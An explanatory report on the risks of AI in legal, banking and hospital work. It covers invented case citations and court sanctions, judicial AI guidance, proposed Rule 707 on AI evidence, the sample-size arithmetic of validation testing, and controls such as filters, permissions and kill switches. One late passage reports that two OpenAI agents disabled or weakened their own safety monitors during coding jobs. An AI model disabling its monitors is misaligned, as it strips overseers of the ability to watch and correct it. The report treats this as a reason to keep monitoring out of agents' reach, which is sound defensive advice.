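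A lawyer can cite a case invented by AI without having decided to use AI. A senior Crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A ban on chatbots alone would not have prevented this error.

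### Two lawyers' filings, in 2023 and 2026

In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger sued an airline in New York, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's argument that he had sued too late, and a colleague signed the reply without checking the cases. Six of the decisions it cited did not exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find several of them, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to file copies, so they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer that it was in the main legal databases.

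In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as an author of the false decisions. He held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate, though he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

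On 18 February 2026, in Fletcher v. Experian, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding 21 invented quotations or serious misstatements of law or fact in her reply brief. When the court asked for an explanation, she named the legal research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not determine which tool had produced the errors. Vaquill quotes the court as saying it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been "more forthcoming".

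Both courts asked whether the lawyer had checked the material and been honest afterwards, and neither needed to know why a model had invented it. An accurate account of the model's internal computation would not have helped the lawyers, because anyone could have found the errors by looking up the cases.

Penalties can be much heavier. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in Lnu v. Blanche, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. They had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that they had used AI. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs.

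### What a citation check can establish

Looking up a citation will catch an invented case, but a real case can also mislead a court. Suppose a model drafts a brief claiming that landlords must repair a broken boiler within 24 hours, and supports this with a quotation from an appeal judgment.

| Check | Error it catches | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judgment exist? | An invented case | It may be about parking |
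| Do the quoted words appear in it? | An invented quotation | The words may be the tenant's argument, which the court rejected |
| Did the court decide what the brief claims? | A real case misdescribed | A higher court may have reversed the decision |
| Is the decision still good law? | An outdated authority | The brief may omit a stronger case for the landlord |

Software can largely automate the first two checks. The third requires a lawyer to read the judgment, a task many people use a model to avoid. Even checking every citation in the brief won't reveal a case that the model left out. This matters because US lawyers must disclose binding authority that directly contradicts their argument if their opponent has not done so.

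Deleting a false citation doesn't repair the argument it supported. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had removed invented cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them, which the court called a cover-up. Penalties and costs came to more than $110,000, the largest sum in Charlotin's US entries involving lawyers.

### How accurate legal research tools are

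Vendors of specialist legal tools have argued that searching a legal database before answering prevents their tools from inventing citations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* (released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025). They put about 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

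By that definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Most of the specialist tools' errors would have passed a simple check that the case existed. Some answers confused a party's argument with the court's decision, and others relied on law that a later court had overturned. The researchers included difficult questions, some with false premises, so the rates don't measure how often the tools failed in ordinary work.

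In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of how lawyers, ChatGPT and the specialist tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage answered 200 US legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The score combined accuracy, the quality of the sources cited and how suitable the answer was for a client or colleague. These scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford rates, and the test left out the products of the two largest vendors. The results still weaken the assumption that a lawyer working without AI is the safer choice.

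Both tests used older models than those now on sale, so a firm choosing a tool today needs new results on its own kind of work. In United States v. Farris (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. General chatbots still appear most often among the tools identified in Charlotin's list. ChatGPT or another GPT model accounts for about 57 of the 117 US lawyer cases in which the list names a tool, but the tool is unknown in most cases.

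### When judges use a model

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI to judges in December 2023 and last updated it in October 2025. The guidance accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work, as long as the judge checks the result. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research the judge can't verify independently. Judges must not enter private information into public chatbots. They remain personally responsible for anything issued in their name, but generally do not have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

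In VP Evans v HMRC, a 2025 tax case, the tribunal judge voluntarily disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents and had checked the summaries himself. He considered the task suitable for AI because he was deciding a procedural dispute on paper and did not have to judge whether any witness was truthful.

US federal courts received interim guidance in July 2025 that permits them to use AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding a case. The same month, two federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both drafts had been issued before the usual review. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), a blog post for the software company Everlaw, describes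 a panel of three judges where the discussion favoured practical limits on AI in judges' offices over blanket bans.

The duty to give reasons sets a stricter limit than this guidance. English judges must explain their decisions well enough for the parties and an appeal court to understand why one side won. US federal judges must state their findings of fact and conclusions of law in civil trials without a jury. In both systems, the reasons must be the judge's own. A judge who decides that a witness was lying can meet that duty even if a model tidies the paragraph explaining why. If the judge asks the model who should win and adopts its answer, the written reasons may be persuasive, but they do not record anyone's actual reasons for the decision.

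An appeal court would struggle to tell from a judgment's text alone whether the reasoning was the judge's or a language model's. The English Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in Crinion v IG Markets (2013), where a judge had copied about 94% of his judgment from one side's written argument. The court strongly criticised him but upheld the decision, because the remaining text showed he had considered the other side's case. A judge who drafts with a model would be wise to keep notes made before using it. The EU AI Act will add duties for tools that help judges research or apply the law, because it classes these tools as high-risk.

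### AI output as evidence

Checking sources also does not solve the problem when the output is itself evidence, such as a witness statement. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Even if every fact in such a statement were correct, the words and emphasis would not be the witness's. The Court of Appeal left the attacker's four-year sentence in place but held, according to Bot Mutiny, that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

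Another problem arises when a party offers a model's conclusion as proof. Suppose an insurer has a language model read 5,000 repair invoices, and it classifies 1,200 as inflated. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires reliable methods from an expert who relies on that result in testimony, but the rule does not clearly apply if the result is presented by a clerk who only typed the instruction. Proposed Rule 707 would extend the reliability requirement to the clerk's evidence.

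The original draft covered "machine-generated evidence", a term that many commentators found too broad. The judges and lawyers who advise on federal evidence rules revised it in May 2026, as Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains. The new version covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party offering it would have to establish that the output

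- will help the judge or jury,
- rests on sufficient facts or data,
- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A party relying on a system's output would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

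Under the committee's draft note, a court should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, unless the party has an expert describe how developers trained the system and shows, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Measured reliability could therefore make up for a lack of explainability. To estimate the error rate, the insurer might have an adjuster classify a random sample of 400 invoices without seeing the model's answers. If the model disagreed with the adjuster on 20, the error rate would be about 5%, assuming the adjuster was right. The court would still want to know whether the errors favoured the insurer.

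Another question in the draft note is whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A New York court encountered this problem in Matter of Weber (2024), where an expert had used Copilot to check his estimate of an investment's value but could not remember what he had typed. The judge entered the same question into Copilot on three court computers and received $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and $951,000. The answers differ by only 0.3%, but the court had no way to tell which, if any, was right. It held that lawyers in that court must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the judge can test its reliability. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar case in September 2026 in which another expert had taken a similar risk by using ChatGPT to help create his report.

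Rule 707 is not in force. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet to solve. In May, the committee decided to hear from technical experts before seeking comments on its revised text. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* gives October 2026 as the date of the symposium on whether the rule is needed. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule exists, judges must decide case by case whether to hold AI evidence to the reliability they would expect of an expert.

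### The secret risk score in State v. Loomis

Courts disagreed over unexplained software long before language models. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis contested the six-year prison sentence a Wisconsin judge gave him after seeing a report from COMPAS, a program that rated him at high risk of committing further crimes. The maker of COMPAS treated the program's weighting of each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy kept him from challenging the score's accuracy.

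The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that the program used, and because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges about the program's secrecy and about studies suggesting that such scores may treat minority defendants unfairly. Nine years later, the EU Court of Justice took a stricter view of trade secrets in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

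Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis even if it had been a Wisconsin rule, because the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing. A defendant in his position would still have to rely on the constitutional right to due process and the judge's duty to explain the sentence.

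## Turning legal duties into tests and keeping them passed

Few of the rules for banks, hospitals and lawyers set numerical limits. Regulation B requires accurate reasons for refusing credit, and the EU AI Act will require overseers who can interpret a system's output correctly, but neither sets an error rate at which a firm must reject a model. The draft note to proposed Rule 707 would accept a low error rate in place of an explanation, without defining "low". A firm therefore has to choose its own measures and limits, and it should record why it chose them because an examiner or a court may ask.

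### From a duty to a test

A firm that starts with the metrics its software already reports tends to measure whatever is easy to count. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, recommend that financial institutions define correct, incomplete and unsafe behaviour for each use before choosing any metric. They argue from their experience at Prometeia, a consultancy that validates such systems, rather than from an experiment. Applying the same approach to a legal duty gives six steps.

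1. Describe the decision and who bears the harm. A bank might write that the model recommends approving or refusing personal loans and that an officer decides. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, and a wrong approval harms the bank and perhaps the borrower.
2. Set a risk tier for this use, for example by the criteria that the OCC (2026) suggests to its examiners.
3. Rewrite each duty as something staff can count. "Give accurate reasons" might become the share of refusals in which a stated reason had no effect on the recommendation.
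4. Set the threshold before anyone sees the results. It helps to convert percentages into people: if the bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year, a 1% error rate affects 200 of them and a 0.1% rate affects 20.
5. Choose the evidence, including which cases to test and who will mark the answers.
6. Name someone who can refuse approval. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from experts who are independent and have enough standing to get a model changed. Some banks are starting to use AI agents to help with validation, and *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) insists that an agent must never have the authority to waive a test or approve a model.

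The table applies these steps to three uses in the United States. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from any rule.

| Use | Duty | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan recommendation | Give accurate reasons (Regulation B) | Refusals in which a stated reason did not affect the recommendation | Under 1% | 299 varied refusals, rerun with the stated facts altered, with no failures |
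| Loan recommendation | Do not discriminate (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Gap in approval rates between paired applications that differ only in, say, religion | Under 1 percentage point, including the margin of error | About 5,000 pairs for each trait |
| Loan recommendation | Avoid unsafe practices (federal banking law) | Time needed to stop the model and pass applications to staff | 15 minutes | Two timed drills a year |
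| Discharge summary | Cover the outcome of the stay and follow-up care (Medicare's conditions for hospitals) | Summaries that omit or misstate a medicine, allergy or appointment | Under 1% in each main patient group | 299 records per group, checked by a clinician against the full chart, with no failures |
| Discharge summary | Have the responsible clinician authenticate the record (Medicare's conditions) | Statements whose link leads to a passage that doesn't support them | Under 2% | 500 statements from 500 records, with no more than four failures |
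| Legal research memo | Cite real authorities accurately (candour) | Invented cases or quotations | None in any filed document | A lookup of every citation |
| Legal research memo | Check the tool as far as the task requires (competence) | Memos that misstate a decision or miss a controlling one | Under 5% | 59 memos on past questions, checked by a lawyer, with no failures |
| Legal research memo | Protect client information (confidentiality) | Client facts sent to a tool that learns from them | None | Contract terms, and a search of the request logs |

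A threshold determines whether the firm approves the system, but it doesn't make the remaining errors lawful. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent clerical or electronic errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A lender that knowingly accepted one wrong notice in every hundred would struggle to describe those errors as inadvertent. Discrimination law has no permitted gap between religions either, so the one-point limit in the table reflects only the smallest gap a test of that size can detect.

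The threshold for invented citations can be zero because a lawyer can look up every citation before filing. A hospital can't have a second clinician reread the full chart for every discharge summary, so it has to estimate the error rate from a sample.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails at a rate p, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A firm that wants to rule out the rate p at 95% confidence needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so

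n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure (−2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). A rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests, and a rate of 0.01% takes almost 30,000. As an approximation, n tests without a failure rule out rates above 3/n. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 299 tests only about one time in twenty.

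By the same arithmetic, a small test establishes little. For example, Khatchadourian and Franco got 16 matching outputs from a small model in one condition, but these don't rule out that as many as 17% of runs would differ.

One failure in 299 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To rule out a failure rate of 1% despite one failure, the firm needs 473 tests, and for 0.1% it needs about 4,740. The firm should decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a system with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

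Allowing no failures can also lead a firm to reject a good system. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has one-tenth the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. Running 473 tests and allowing one failure cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting the system to about 8%.

Whether one failure should worry a firm depends on the failure rate it is trying to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how well 520 tests distinguish one failure rate from another half as large. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a result of no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, since a 1% rate would normally produce about five failures. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favours the higher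 rate by 1.5 to 1.

A reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way, however many other tests it passes. If a model recommends a fatal dose once, the hospital should find out why, even if the overall failure rate is below the accepted threshold.

Ordinary testing is impractical for the rarest harms. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean independent tests can't provide modest evidence of safety (enough to halve the odds of the higher of the two failure rates being compared) when that higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A firm can learn more from tests that unsafe systems usually fail and safe ones usually pass. In one of her examples, an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would be about a 0.1% failure rate. For harms that are both rare and severe, a firm may do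 best to take the dangerous step away from the model, as UpDoc did with its dose calculation.

### Why similar prompts count for less

Running each prompt once isn't enough, because identical runs can produce different responses. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Google model gave unsafe responses in about 5.5% of runs at temperature zero, with the prompts and settings fixed. Testing each prompt only one to three times would have missed many of these failures.

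Repeating a prompt mostly provides information about that prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a prompt changed little after 20 to 50 runs. A bank that tests a model on one application 299 times learns almost nothing about how the model treats other applicants.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

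design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (B − 1)ρ, where B is the number of tests in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. Suppose a bank rewrites each of 100 past applications in five ways, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 tests are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. If none fails, the bank can rule out a failure rate above about 1.8%, compared with 0.6% if all 500 tests were independent.

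The loss can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per rule, and models tended to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong. The design effect was about 40, so the benchmark was worth only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widened the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, 2,400 responses (20 to each of 120 prompts) were worth about 407 independent ones.

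A bank can't take ρ from studies like these, because ρ depends on the task. It also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, since every result is the same. The usual margin of error is unreliable here too, because it is zero when there are no failures, however few tests the bank ran. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using that formula with fewer than a few hundred items. The cautious choice is to count each original application once, which is correct when all its versions succeed or fail together, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. The bank above would then have 100 tests and could rule out a failure rate of about 3% or more.

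Repeated runs are still useful for finding failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster on particular inputs, although some models had none in 100,000 runs on certain tasks. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using early results to predict which apparently safe prompts are most likely to fail, and running those again. A bank that does this should keep the results separate from its random sample, because choosing difficult cases inflates the measured failure rate.

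### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong cases. Public benchmarks help in choosing between models, but Payzun and colleagues point out that they leave out a bank's own products, policies and documents. They also usually test a model alone, whereas a bank's application may search files, call other programs and pass difficult cases to staff. A model that scores well on questions about company accounts may still fail if the bank's search software gives it last year's lending policy.

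The best test cases usually come from the firm's own records, with known failures and difficult examples added. The firm should set some cases aside for the final test. If staff keep rewording the model's instructions until all 299 cases pass, those cases no longer provide independent evidence, and the firm needs new ones.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 discharge summaries and finds serious errors in 20, or 2%, which is within its limit of 3%. Nine of those 20 are among the 900 summaries for patients who speak English (1%), and 11 are among the 100 for patients who needed an interpreter (11%). Applying the limit to each group would reveal the problem, but it requires more cases. Ruling out a 1% rate separately in five groups takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 tests with no serious errors.

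Because experts are expensive, many firms use a second language model to grade the outputs. Payzun and colleagues list ways these judges can go wrong. They may favour longer answers, confident citations (even invented ones) and outputs from models of the same family or, in the extreme case, their own. Using several judges helps, but they can share a weakness and agree on a wrong answer.

An unreliable judge also undermines the sample-size calculation. If it detects only half of all serious errors, 299 outputs that it passes rule out a true error rate of 2% or more, rather than 1% or more. A hospital can estimate the judge's detection rate by having clinicians independently mark a sample that includes summaries with known errors, then calculating the share of errors the judge catches.

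Evaluations of AI agents that assist validators also need a fair baseline. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions* warns that comparing agent-assisted validation with manual work credits the agent with improvements that come from digitised evidence and fixed software tests. An agent could even get credit for repeating a discrepancy that those tests had already reported. The paper proposes keeping a workflow that uses no language model, to serve as both the baseline and a fallback.

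### Validating a model whose weights the vendor keeps

Most firms must do all this without access to the model's internals. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may not receive a vendor's code or data, but still considers validating vendor products an important part of managing model risk. Its guidance excludes language models, but the same reasoning applies to them.

A firm should ask the vendor for the exact model version, how long it will remain available, and which parts of the service can change without notice, including the weights, filters and hidden standing instructions. The vendor should also disclose the model's known weaknesses, its test results by task, language and group, and, as far as possible, the sources and cut-off date of its training data. A claim of "95% accuracy" is of little use unless the firm knows which cases the vendor tested and what it counted as correct.

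Black-box testing, in which the firm sends inputs and examines outputs, can answer many of the questions in the table above. It can estimate how often the model fails on the firm's own cases and how much results vary between identical runs. It can also test whether results differ between groups and what happens when someone changes a fact. It can't establish what the model would do with a kind of input that nobody tried. It also can't rule out that published test cases were in the model's training data, which is one more reason to use private records. The results apply only to the version tested.

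The firm can often obtain more evidence from the software around the model. Payzun and colleagues call tests "grey-box" if they include partial records, such as the passages the system retrieved, and "white-box" if they examine every step, including calls to other programs. Neither kind of test requires the model's weights. If a discharge summary omits a penicillin allergy, these records can show whether the allergy reached the model. If it didn't, the hospital needs to repair its search software, because a better model would not fix the omission.

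Contracts should secure protections that testing can't provide. The most useful term is probably a fixed model version, with, say, 90 days' notice before the vendor withdraws it and access to both the old and new versions during that time. A firm also needs prompt notice of incidents, access to logs, limits on how the vendor uses the firm's data, help in answering supervisors and courts, and the right to suspend the service without penalty. A small hospital may not be able to get these terms from a large vendor, but it can still refuse to use the product for work where an unannounced change could hurt a patient.

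### Changes, logs and withdrawal

A system may change after it passes its tests. Payzun and colleagues propose treating any new language model, search component, instruction template, filter or connection to another program as a controlled change. The firm would then rerun the cases it had accepted, its known failures and its high-risk scenarios. Device makers with an FDA-approved change plan similarly test each change listed in the plan.

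Comparing the old and new versions case by case can reveal changes that the overall error rate misses. If an update corrects ten wrong loan refusals and introduces ten others, the error rate is unchanged, but ten applicants who would have got loans now won't. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a medical review, recommends setting the validation criteria before an update, documenting the approval and keeping the ability to return to the previous version. Returning to the previous version depends on the vendor still offering it.

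Logs let the firm reconstruct a decision later. Khatchadourian and Franco recorded the full prompt and response, the time, the model and software versions, the decoding settings and the exact passages retrieved, with a version number for the document collection. The passages and version number matter because a lending policy may have changed by the time an applicant complains. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that hospitals also record how the clinician interpreted the output when it materially affected care. The review describes the goal as "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation", which is a sensible limit because the logs contain so much private information.

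Performance can also drift even if the firm changes nothing, because customers, patients and documents change. Suppose a hospital expects serious errors in 1% of its discharge summaries. Each month it checks a random sample of 100 and raises an alarm if it finds four or more serious errors. While the error rate stays at 1%, the hospital will get a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, it has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month. It would need larger samples to detect a smaller rise as quickly, or to detect a rise confined to one ward.

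Monthly samples will seldom catch rare failures. Complaints, near misses and staff overrides of the model are better places to look. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC framework covers monitoring of infrequent but harmful events as well as average performance. After an incident, the firm should contain the fault, search its logs for other people affected, correct their cases and report to the vendor and authorities where the law requires it. For example, a bank that finds the model missed an applicant's second salary should recheck other refused applicants who had two employers. The firm should also add the original case to its test set.

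The firm should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system, who can order the withdrawal, and how staff will work without the system. If the only person who can order a shutdown is the executive whose bonus depends on the model, the control is weak even if the shutdown mechanism works.

### What banks and hospitals do in practice

Banks appear poorly prepared to withdraw AI models. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a malfunctioning model. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if they think they are behind. Even if the true share is well below 72%, many banks would fail the stopping test in the table above.

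The evidence on hospitals is better. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey answered by 2,174 hospitals. The questions about testing were about predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of falling, and covered whether hospitals had evaluated it on their own patients' data.

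| Practice, for most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals using such models |
|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 65.6% |
| Checked for bias | 52.9% |
| Monitored after deployment | 53.3% |
| Did all three | 46.7% |
| Did none of the three | 32.6% |

These are hospitals' own reports, and the survey did not cover how good the checks were. Most of the frameworks in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, set a higher standard, treating validation or evaluation as a core part of governing AI. Predictive models are easier to check than language models, because a hospital can compare a prediction that a patient will fall with what happened, while someone has to read a language model's summary to find its errors. Of the hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their models, 28% had already connected a language model to their patient records.

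Adoption has since accelerated. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 61% had tools from their records vendor and 85% had tools from other outside developers. Two-thirds of the hospitals using AI for discharge summaries relied solely on their records vendor, so one update by a large vendor could change the summaries at many hospitals at once.

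## Controls around the model and review by people

A bank or hospital that can't retrain its vendor's model can still control what the model receives, what it may output, and what other software does with the result. The table orders six such controls from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it only makes likelier | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model receives the text | The model follows it | A forbidden answer, perhaps late in a long conversation |
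| Retrieval from approved sources | The search covers only those documents | The answer is correct | A real quotation beside a wrong conclusion |
| Input and output filters | Text that matches an exact rule goes no further | Harmful text in other wording is also blocked | Complaints about blocked requests, while misses stay hidden |
| Constrained decoding | The answer has a permitted form | The answer is the right one | A valid-looking answer that is wrong |
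| Limits on data and actions | The system can't open a file or make a payment without permission | It uses its permissions sensibly | Harm from an action that the permissions allowed |
| A fixed rule decides and the model only drafts | The decision follows the rule for the recorded facts | The recorded facts and the letter are accurate | A decision that fits the record but not the person |

### Instructions and approved sources

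Instructions are easy to change, but their effect can fade during a long task. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as tasks went on, although further training helped. A bank that tests the instruction "do not give investment advice" only in the opening messages of a conversation could miss failures that begin after the fortieth message.

In retrieval, software searches a set of approved documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version designed with a Los Angeles court. The system helps reviewers check requests for default judgment, which a court can grant to a creditor when the person sued doesn't respond.

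For each legal requirement, the software fetches up to ten pages of the case file, and a model picks out relevant quotations and tables. An ordinary program then looks for each one in the original filing, replaces the model's version with the exact wording, and discards any it can't find. The model uses the remaining quotations and tables to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

This procedure keeps invented quotations out of the evidence, but the conclusion can still be wrong. On its own, the tool was right 98% of the time on whether the file contained a proper sworn declaration, and 87% of the time on the date of the last payment and the deadline for suing. In medicine, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that searched more than 1,000 guidelines accepted by Spanish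 medical associations, and the tool still suggested some wrong diagnoses.

### Filters and constrained decoding

A filter is a separate program that checks text entering or leaving the model. Some filters apply an exact rule, such as blocking anything that contains a 16-digit card number. Others use a second model to make a judgment, such as whether a text amounts to investment advice, and these produce both false positives and false negatives.

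Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers from a bank's chatbot contain investment advice. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 bad answers and 99 good ones. Customers will complain about the 99 good answers that were blocked, but the bank will learn of the five bad answers that got through only if someone looks for them.

Constrained decoding works inside the procedure that picks each token. The software sets the probability of every disallowed option to zero and scales up the others:

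p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j)

where the sum runs over the allowed options. In the earlier toy case of a customer asking for a refund, the model denied the request with a probability of 1.9%. If the firm disallows that option, the probabilities of looking up the order, escalating the case and asking a question rise slightly, to 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. The probability of a denial is now exactly zero at any temperature, whereas learned steering could only reduce it.

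The guarantee covers only the form of the answer. Suppose a bank restricts the model's answer to "approve" or "refuse", and an applicant uploads an unreadable bank statement. Without the constraint, the model might give 2% of the probability to "approve", 1% to "refuse" and 97% to other text, such as a request for a better copy. With the constraint, the two allowed answers share all the probability, so "approve" gets 67% and the log shows a fairly confident approval even though the statement was unreadable.

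Adding a third option, "refer to an officer", reduces this problem, and a sudden rise in referrals gives the bank an early warning. A free-text box for reasons leaves that part of the form unconstrained.

### Permissions and fixed rules

Permissions work best when a program outside the model enforces them. If a payment system refuses any refund above £200 and caps total refunds at £5,000 a day, a hijacked agent can't lose the bank more than that each day through refunds. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank may document who or what can invoke a system, which data it can access and which actions it can take. The bank may also treat broad permissions as an opening for attackers.

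Limits on the data a model can read don't fully control what it uses, because it can infer information it isn't allowed to read. A lending model with no access to medical records might infer an illness from payments to a clinic. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that US examiners have paid particular attention to whether banks' AI tools use, or draw conclusions from, information outside their authority.

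The Korea Times reports that two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs in October 2026, and that OpenAI has not determined why (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Whatever the cause, the lesson for any firm is to keep monitoring and permissions where an agent can't change them.

The strongest arrangement is to keep the model from making the decision. A bank can use a scorecard to decide a loan application and have the model draft the letter, much as UpDoc's software calculates an insulin dose from a clinician's rules. A program can also insert the decision, the loan amount and the reasons as fixed text, so that the model writes only the sentences around them. A wrong income figure would still produce a wrong decision, and the model's sentences could still mislead the applicant, for instance by suggesting that a second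 application would succeed.

Many tasks, such as writing a discharge summary or a legal argument, have no fixed rule that defines a good result, so hospitals and law firms have to rely more on people to check the output.

### Stopping the system and working without it

US examiners began asking banks about AI kill switches in 2026. By July, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations, according to Tolomia, who cites Reuters. Examiners ask whether the bank can shut a system down in an emergency, which people or roles have the power to step in, and whether it has a documented backup plan. They also ask how the bank would separate itself from a vendor whose system an attacker had compromised. The agencies have treated this mainly as fact-finding and have not required particular practices.

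*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that in the autumn US regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

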